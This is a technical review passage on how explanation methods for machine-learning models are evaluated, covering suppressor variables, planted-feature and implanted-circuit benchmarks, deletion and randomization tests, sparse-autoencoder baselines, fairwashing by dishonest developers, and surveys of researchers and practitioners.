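With $c=0.8$ and $s_1=2.5\,s_2$, the suppressor's weight is twice the informative feature's, so looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem.

The coin-flip version gives numbers that are easy to check. The first five rows of the table explain the prediction $z=1$ at the input (0, −1), and the last three describe the model as a whole.

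| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME, up to a common factor | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change needed to reach the decision boundary | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Rise in mean squared error after setting the feature to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
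| Pattern: covariance between the feature and the output | 1 | 0 |

In this example, interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the suppressor all the credit because $x_1$ happens to equal its average, and only Pattern gives it zero. Wilming and colleagues found that suppressors also get zero from two methods based on the model's average output at each value of a feature, and from a version of the Shapley value based on explained variance. All of these take the correlations in the data into account, but that isn't enough, since conditional SHAP does too and still credits the suppressor. The paper's printed formulas for Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals contain errors, but its conclusion that both involve the suppressor is correct. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that SHAP, LIME and anchors,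 among others, failed to reject suppressors.

Popular faithfulness metrics delete or alter highly scored features and check whether the model gets worse. The rows on squared error show that it does get worse without the suppressor $x_2$, so a method that highlights $x_2$ looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these metrics share the limitations of the methods they are used to assess.

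### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Haufe and colleagues consider these scores misleading. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that a feature with a significantly nonzero score be associated with the target:

$$x_j\text{ has a nonzero score}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j\text{ and }y\text{ are not independent.}$$

They argue that most uses of attributions depend on this property. Without it, a scientist who reads a high score for age as evidence that the disease is related to age would be wrong, and a doctor might reject a good model because it appears to rely on something irrelevant.

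One reply is that the model does use $x_2$, so an explanation of the model should reflect that. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ breaks and always returns 0, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Someone who can alter only $x_2$ can change the prediction at (0, −1). An engineer who had read that $x_2$ has no importance would not expect either effect.

Both positions are correct because they concern different questions. The table also includes a case where the target is the product of two independent features, each +1 or −1, and the model returns that product.

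| Question | $x_1$ in $x_1-x_2$ | $x_2$ in $x_1-x_2$ | Either feature in $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change when only this feature changes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does this feature alone help to predict the target? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it help someone who has observed the other feature? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it help when someone sets the other feature by intervention? | Yes | No | Yes |

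The engineer is asking the first question, while the statistical association property is about the second. The last column reveals a weakness of that property. Neither feature of the product is associated with the target by itself, so neither may get a nonzero score, although together they determine the target completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this objection themselves. (Their printed example uses features with values 0 and 1, for which it fails, but it works with −1 and +1.)

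They look for a measure that handles both cases, and illustrate the difficulty with a blood test for diabetes. The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast, and the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 125 points to diabetes if $C=0$, but to a healthy patient if $C=100$. Conditional Shapley values therefore associate a larger breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes. This is correct for people with the same glucose reading, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

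The cc-Shapley method keeps SHAP's averaging formula but treats the other features as set by intervention, as in the last question in the table. Forcing the glucose level to 125 would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so $C$ gets a score of zero. The method requires knowledge of which variables cause which, and data alone generally can't establish that.

In a paper first released in 2024 and revised in April 2026, Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers settle such questions before designing a method. Researchers would start with what users need to know and turn that need into a formal problem with a criterion for a correct answer. They would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Improvements such as robustness would come last.

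Haufe and colleagues' examples show why one criterion can't serve everyone. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model is unduly influenced by an applicant's sex, a doctor may ask whether a diagnosis relies on a misleading feature, and a developer may ask which inputs the model doesn't use and could do without. For the developer, a suppressor should count as important. For the regulator, a nonzero weight on sex is ambiguous, because the model may use it to remove the effect of sex from another feature. A formal definition makes clear which of these questions a score can be used to answer, but not whether that is the user's question. They therefore recommend that developers and users work out the definition together.

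### Shapes planted in noise

The same research group has built image benchmarks around the statistical definition. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted four-block T and L shapes in images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the simplest task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. A second task multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two, and a third moves and rotates the shape at random. In the fourth, an XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

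Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise for every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so pixels outside the shape can act as suppressors, which help a model remove noise from pixels inside it. The researchers applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of network and scored only explanations of correctly classified images. One score is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on the shapes. Another measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match them.

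They also scored four baselines that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the image itself. In the XOR task and the task with moving shapes, one of the filters beat nearly all the explanation methods when the background was smoothed noise. Scores were usually lower with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. No method scored best in every test, and networks with similar accuracy could get very different explanations.

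The edge filter succeeds partly because of the benchmark's design. To make the task with moving shapes learnable, Clark and colleagues gave the shape a weight of 0.375 against the smoothed background, compared with 0.02 in the simplest task. This makes the shapes stand out, which helps any method that finds edges. They advise caution about these results. The benchmark still shows that a plausible-looking map need not depend on the model, since an edge filter produces such maps without one.

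The scoring also depends on which question the explanation should answer. An explanation loses points for reporting that the network uses the background to remove noise. The XOR task doesn't quite fit the statistical definition. Each shape is equally often positive and negative in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class, but the benchmark counts the pixels of both shapes as important. *XAI-TRIS* allows for this with a broader definition that also accepts features associated with the target "by construction".

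Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from explanations of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and then measures how strongly each feature varies with that linear function's output among nearby data points. PatternLocal uses this output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

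In their main example, two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the label through the sign of their product, and a disturbance $d$ affects both measurements:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. This product's derivative with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is rarely zero. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of exactly zero in the paper's derivation, which assumes that features are correlated in the same way near the input as in the whole dataset. That assumption generally fails when the method weights close points much more heavily. In a very small neighbourhood, the three features vary almost independently, and PatternLocal returns scores in nearly the same proportions as the original linear explanation. The paper's simulation gave $x_3$ a score close to zero, so the problem may be small for wider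 neighbourhoods.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes, but the edge filters matched or beat it when shapes moved across smoothed noise. The filters did poorly in the paper's examples of brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less distinct edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to bring its explanations close to the known answers on separate validation images, which ordinary users can't do because they don't have known answers.

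### The same watermark with different meanings

A planted feature is more revealing if researchers also vary what the model learns about it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photos of cats from 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos in one version of the dataset, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third.

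The networks learned different things. Each was scored by the chance that it ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Networks from the first version scored 0.92 on similar test images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks from the second version scored 0.89 in both cases. If attribution methods show what a model has learned, the watermark should matter much more in explanations of the first group.

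The importance the methods gave to the watermark barely depended on whether it had been informative in training. The researchers applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to the same test images with and without the watermark. With it, pixels in that area got about twice the average importance, whether the network had learned from an informative or an uninformative watermark. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, and whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

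Unlike the results from the suppressor benchmarks, this result doesn't depend on choosing the statistical definition, because the networks behaved differently. But the researchers took the absolute value of every score, so a watermark that pushes the output towards "dog" looks the same as one whose effects the network cancels out. Signed scores might have distinguished the two groups better.

A further experiment reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three versions. This can happen with Integrated Gradients because it multiplies a gradient by the distance from the baseline, and a baseline of 0 means black under one code and white under the other. Clark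 and colleagues conclude that visually prominent parts of an image drive the scores more than what the network has learned does. Their evidence covers only convolutional networks and five methods, so it doesn't establish this for attribution in general.

### Networks with an implanted circuit

Image benchmarks set what is informative in the data, but not how a network processes it. Tests of circuit discovery need networks whose internal algorithm is known. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one source of such networks, Tracr, which converts short, readable programs into transformers. The resulting networks look unnatural because most of their weights are zero.

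In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train more realistic networks to implement the same circuits. They assign each step of the algorithm to a component of a new network, then swap that component's activations between two inputs, as in the interchange tests of the previous section. They train the network to make its output change exactly as the algorithm's does.

Components without an assigned step may still take part in the computation, so Gupta and colleagues swap these components' activations too, and penalise any swap that moves the output away from the correct answer. In the 16 networks of their main evaluation, both kinds of swap had the desired effect every time on validation data. The full collection contains 86 networks, including one with a simplified circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben.

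They then ran five discovery methods on the 16 networks. A method scores 1 if it ranks every connection of the implanted circuit above all others, and about 0.5 if it ranks connections at random. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC also did better than edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, but not better than a version of it that uses integrated gradients. The paper describes ACDC and this version as equally good, but 16 networks may be too few to reveal a difference.

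The training procedure may have influenced this ranking. The finished networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded, and this would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The implanted circuit is also only approximately the full explanation of the network's output. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

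### From constructed cases to ordinary models

Researchers sometimes treat a circuit found by hand in an ordinary language model as the known answer. *S^3martCirc* (2026) does this with the original circuit for the Anna and Ben task, and counts how many of its components each discovery method recovers. Gupta and colleagues warn that nobody has established that this circuit is the one the model uses. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different combinations of method and metric find different parts of the circuit, and none finds all of it. This could mean that the methods are incomplete or that the reference circuit is wrong.

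*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes ordinary pretrained language models, instead measures how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour. Its score combines this agreement over a range of circuit sizes (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). This allows comparisons on realistic models, but their correct circuits are unknown, and several different circuits may agree with the model equally well. In *MIB*, attribution methods and methods that optimise masks did best, whereas on the implanted circuits mask learning did worse than ACDC. Differences in the models, tasks or scores could each explain this, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on the other.

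A single constructed case can refute a general claim. For example, one suppressor variable is enough to show that a high SHAP score doesn't imply an association with the target. Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. This doesn't follow if the method failed because of those networks' unusually small gradients, which ordinary training may not produce.

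Success is harder to generalise because each implanted network performs a single task, while a language model performs many with the same components. A method that recovers all 86 circuits could still fail when tasks share components, which the benchmark does not test. Haufe and colleagues accept that known-answer tests can validate a method only partially, and recommend adding a mathematical analysis wherever possible.

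## Faithfulness scores and sanity checks on trained models

An ordinary trained model has no planted shape or implanted circuit to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore alter the input, the training data or the model's weights and measure what changes. Each resulting score estimates a specific quantity, but people often treat a good score as proof of the much broader claim that the explanation is faithful.

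### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, also known as pixel flipping, the tester removes features in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and runs the model after each step. Removing a feature means replacing its value with another, such as black for a pixel. Let $s$ be the model's score for the class it originally predicted, and let $x^{\setminus S_k}$ be the input after replacing the $k$ highest-ranked of its $d$ features. The deletion score is the average height of the resulting curve:

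$$D=\frac1{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s\bigl(x^{\setminus S_k}\bigr)$$

A low value means the model's score fell quickly, which is a good result for the explanation. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a high average is better.

Two related scores for text use a single set $R$ of words instead of a ranking. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score after deleting $R$, and should be high. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything except $R$, and should be low. Both support only narrow claims. For example, a sufficiency of 0 means that the model's score stays the same when all words outside $R$ are deleted. For $R$ to be a sufficient reason in the logical sense, the score would have to stay up whatever the other words were.

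Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a film review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "funny". The model adds 0.6 to its score if at least one of "superb" and "wonderful" is present, and 0.4 if "funny" is present. "Superb" has the better sufficiency, because the score is 0.6 when only "superb" is kept and 0.4 when only "funny" is kept. But "funny" has the better comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting "superb" leaves "wonderful" in place and the score unchanged.

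### Two replacement values, two winners

The result of a deletion test also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a bank's model computes the score $2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in units of £10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 4 scores 10. Explanation A ranks income first, and B ranks savings first. If the test replaces a feature with zero, deleting income lowers the score by 6 and deleting savings lowers it by 4, so the test favours A. The average applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 1. If the test uses these averages instead, the drops are 2 for income and 3 for savings, and it favours B.

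| Replacement value | Scores as A removes features | $D$ for A | Scores as B removes features | $D$ for B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10, 4, 0 | 4.67 | 10, 6, 0 | 5.33 | A |
| Average | 10, 8, 5 | 7.67 | 10, 7, 5 | 7.33 | B |

Insertion produces the same reversal. Replacing values with zero compares the applicant with someone who has nothing, while replacing them with averages compares the applicant with a typical one. Both comparisons are reasonable, so the test can't show which explanation is better until someone decides which comparison matters.

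The choice has large effects on real models too. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) used two versions of the deletion test to score the explanations that RISE, a method based on random masks, gave for an image classifier. They scored 0.411 on one version and 0.256 on the other. Switching to the paper's improved explanation method lowered the first score only to 0.354, so changing the test made more difference than changing the method. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that painting image patches in their own average colour hides less information from a model than painting them all in one fixed colour.

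### Inputs unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may fall only because an image with black holes looks unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution methods with random removal and concluded that the score falls both because the images look strange and because important pixels are lost. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report that a plain removal score sometimes rates completely random explanations above ones that match a known answer.

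Testers usually average the deletion curve over a dataset, which can hide a group of explanations that caused no drop. The area under a curve also hides its shape. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first, then stalled.

### Retraining without the removed features

In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its test accuracy. Retraining ensures that the network isn't tested on unfamiliar kinds of input. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the label that the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

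ROAR tests a retrained model, so its result describes the data rather than the original model. Suppose a table records income in two identical columns and the model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first column is correct, but a model retrained without that column would use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate the explanation as poor.

The holes can also reveal the label. If an explainer marks a pixel on the left of every cat photograph and one on the right of every dog photograph, the new network can classify the images by the hole's position. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that identified this leak. ROAR also requires training a separate model for each explanation method.

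### Small changes

Other scores use small changes to the input. Infidelity measures how well the attributions $\phi$ predict the effect of a random change $I$:

$$\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

An infidelity of zero means that the attributions exactly predict the effect of almost every change drawn from the chosen distribution, but it guarantees nothing about other changes. For $s(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, the gradient is 2, and Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives 1. If $I$ is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the gradient has the lower infidelity, 0.0001 compared with about 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. If $I$ is always 1, which sets the feature to zero, the infidelity is 1 for the gradient and 0 for Integrated Gradients.

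A sensitivity score instead measures how much the explanation itself changes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,x+\delta)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

The true maximum would bound how much the explanation can change for any input within distance $r$ of the original. In practice, testers try a limited number of changes to the input, so they may miss the largest difference. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, even though Fokkema and colleagues proved that useful advice sometimes has to change abruptly.

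### The randomization test and the dispute over it

Until 2018, developers mostly judged saliency maps by eye, according to Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct explanation. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the original. A method useful for debugging should give different maps in both tests.

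The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores lost almost all correlation with those in the original map as soon as the top layers were randomized.

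Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the sanity checks are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test images may be causing the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. It also passed the check on pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

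*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) questions what passing such a check shows. The usual similarity measure is close to its minimum for unrelated noise, so a method that returns new random pixels each time passes with an almost perfect score. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it whatever weights the upper layers have, so the pixel should score zero both before and after randomization.

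In their occlusion tests, which hide parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomization test. The two kinds of test therefore can't both give a general ranking of quality. This result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is the better method, since occlusion tests have the weaknesses described above.

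A failed randomization test is still useful evidence that a method's maps don't distinguish a trained network from a random one on the images tested. A pass shows only that the maps changed, but some researchers conclude more. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomization to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

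### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions. They often judge sparse autoencoders by automatic interpretability, in which one language model describes when a direction is active and another uses the description to predict when it will be active on new text.

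Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings the interpretability scores were similar, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, scores fell almost to chance. A random network still gives each word a consistent signal, so an autoencoder can find directions that respond to single words and are easy to describe. The trained and random models did differ on another measure, the range of words each direction responded to. Later layers of the trained models had directions with a wider range, while directions in the random models responded to only one or a few words.

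*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. Some baselines fixed random values for the autoencoder's directions or for the weights that decide when each direction is active. Another let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, at identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single direction, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, at editing facts in the model.

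The softer baseline is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets training set 36% of each direction's squared length. With fully frozen directions, the editing score was only about 0.6, and the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. Training the directions therefore helps, but an autoencoder can score well on these measures with directions that are still close to random, so a high score doesn't show that it has found the model's own features.

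Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained roughly 67% of the variance, but one of these three recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. With more realistic frequencies, it recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

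Donoho and Elad's theorem guarantees a unique sparsest description here only when a single direction is active, because the largest cosine between any two of so many random directions is about 0.5. The fourth design's success shows that recovery is sometimes possible without this guarantee.

### How often explanations and scores disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets.

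For a neural network that predicts defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

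Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so an overlap of that size between two explanation methods is no evidence that they agree. Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, because the methods measure different things, as they did for AND at (1,1). But users have no good way to choose between them. In a second study, 86% of responses showed people relying on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are correct either, because developers can train a model so that explainers agree on it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes.

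Scores meant to compare the methods also disagree. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 methods. They tested whether scores of the same kind ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. On images, they did in most cases for three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four others. Chance alone would produce about 10% at the significance level used.

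More recent comparisons look similar. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, infidelity was uncorrelated with the other faithfulness scores. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for common-sense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips.

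Shanklin and colleagues argue that such scores test different claims, rather than measuring one quantity badly. The claim a score tests depends on which altered inputs it uses, what counts as a good response and how it combines the results. They think the right score depends on what the explanation is for. This fits the examples above, in which each score gave a correct result for the claim it tested.

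### Testing and repairing the scores

One way to test a faithfulness score is to check whether it can distinguish real explanations from random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes such a comparison by Chan and colleagues, in which sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. This test is weak, because an explanation can be far from random and still be unrelated to the model, like the output of an edge detector.

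Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to repair removal scores. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it gets used to gaps. They then remove a random selection of the top-ranked features, never more than the largest share missing during fine-tuning, and measure how much accuracy falls. The gaps used in fine-tuning don't depend on any explanation, so the shape of an explanation can't reveal the label through them.

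The test mixed increasing amounts of noise into explanations from an established method. A good score should rank the six resulting versions from least to most noisy. In the table, −1 means the right order and +1 means the exact reverse. SG-SQ is a variant of SmoothGrad. Partial removal works like F-Fidelity without the fine-tuning.

| Score | SG-SQ, CIFAR-100 | GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet |
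|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial removal | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisier copies of the explanation almost exactly backwards, and even F-Fidelity made mistakes. On a dataset of film-review sentences, plain removal already gave the right order. The test compares an explanation only with noisier copies of itself, so it doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank two different methods correctly. F-Fidelity's scores also apply to the fine-tuned copy of the model, which may use different features from the deployed model.

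### Scores from an interested party

Everything so far assumes that the developer is honest. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used a protected attribute such as race to make decisions on real inputs, while LIME and SHAP attributed those decisions to harmless features. The deception works because a dishonest developer can make the model behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that both methods use.

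This can fool the faithfulness scores as well. Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant from one ethnic group, with 1 standing for refusal, and the explainer removes features by leaving them blank. The lender adds a rule for forms with blanks that returns 1 if income is filled in and 0 if it isn't. For a refused applicant, the output is then 1 for exactly those versions of the form that include income. A LIME-style linear fit gives income a weight of 1 and ethnicity a weight of 0, and so does SHAP with the blank form as its baseline. This false explanation passes the deletion test because blanking income immediately lowers the output to 0, and it passes the insertion test because restoring income immediately raises the output to 1.

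When a form is complete, however, ethnicity alone determines the decision. A cryptographic proof that the lender computed the explanation correctly would not reveal this, because the lender did compute it correctly. An outsider could detect it by submitting complete forms that differ only in ethnicity.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) reports similar manipulation of explanations for image classifiers. It also tests corrected explanations, filling in removed pixels from their surroundings to limit erratic behaviour on unrealistic images.

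A provider can also get a flattering result without tampering with the model, by choosing which faithfulness score to report. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in a loan refusal notice. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. They modify an existing faithfulness score so that the procedure's choice always scores highest. A bank could report this score accurately, but it would not be evidence for the method, because no other choice of reasons could have scored higher.

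### When a score is good evidence

A faithfulness score is most useful when the altered inputs are the ones the user cares about. Suppose a factory's model raises an alarm based on ten sensors, and a broken sensor reads 0. The engineers have a precise end-task, which is to find a sensor whose failure would change the alarm. Replacing values with 0 is not arbitrary here, because it reproduces the failure.

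The engineers also have to choose the distribution of readings, for example by drawing 1,000 at random from the past month. If setting the named sensor to 0 changes the alarm in 620 of them, the success rate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either way. The result doesn't cover readings from a new machine. The explanations can also always fail on a rare kind of reading without changing the overall rate much, so the engineers should report such groups separately.

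A score of 62% is hard to judge without a baseline. If naming the same sensor every time succeeds in 60% of a separate sample of 1,000 readings, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, so the explanations may be no better than a fixed answer. With 10,000 readings in each sample, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points, and the same difference would show an improvement. If the supplier of the explanations has an interest in the result, someone else should choose the test and draw the readings.

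To answer this question, the engineers could skip the explanations and set each sensor to 0 in turn, which takes ten runs of the model per reading. Attribution methods are more useful when a direct search would take too many runs. For example, finding the five features out of 100 whose joint failure matters most would mean trying about 75 million sets. Scoring an attribution method on this task could show whether it finds better sets than a simple baseline does.

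## Surveys of practice and arguments over what should be proved

The factory engineers in the previous section knew what they wanted to find out before they chose a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers usually develop explanation methods first and look for a purpose later. Their ICML 2026 position paper supports this claim with surveys of published papers and of people who use explanations.

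### What published papers claim to do

The first survey covers 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched abstracts for words such as "explainable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that mainly claimed to study explainability and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study and 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally.

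Moshkovitz and colleagues used the model only to record what papers claim, because they didn't trust it to judge whether a method explains anything. The 56% therefore includes papers whose only faithfulness test was weak.

To check the model, the researchers answered 25 of its more than 12,000 questions themselves and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model got 12% of answers wrong on every question, it would label 12% of papers as having formal definitions even if none did. If it missed half of the papers with definitions and mislabeled no others, the true share would be 22%. The finding that most papers propose methods is safer, because with the same 12% error rate the true share would be about 86%.

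Because of how the questions were worded, the model looked for a definition of explainability or interpretability as a whole, so it may have answered "no" for a paper that precisely defines a narrower concept such as a sufficient reason. Half of the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter studied post-hoc explanations, so the percentages don't describe post-hoc research in particular. The survey also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

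### What 34 users reported

In the second survey, 43 people described a recent project. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine who had used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34 people, 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

Fifteen of the 34 participants didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. When choosing a method, 18 participants considered how easy it was to implement, 16 considered its popularity, and ten considered whether rigorous research supported it. Only three mentioned complying with regulations as a goal.

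Even so, 26 people found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, and only one found them no help. At least seven people therefore found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. An explanation may have prompted a useful idea that the person then tested in some other way, or people may have been mistaken about how much it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood.

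The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which 15 people did. This tests the model and the explanation together. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a correct explanation will highlight the label, but a radiologist may reject the explanation as wrong.

The survey shows that some experienced users can't check their explanations, but it doesn't show how common this is in banks or hospitals. Even if the 34 people were a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval for the 44.1% figure would run from 29% to 61%. The researchers also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

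### What a theory should deliver

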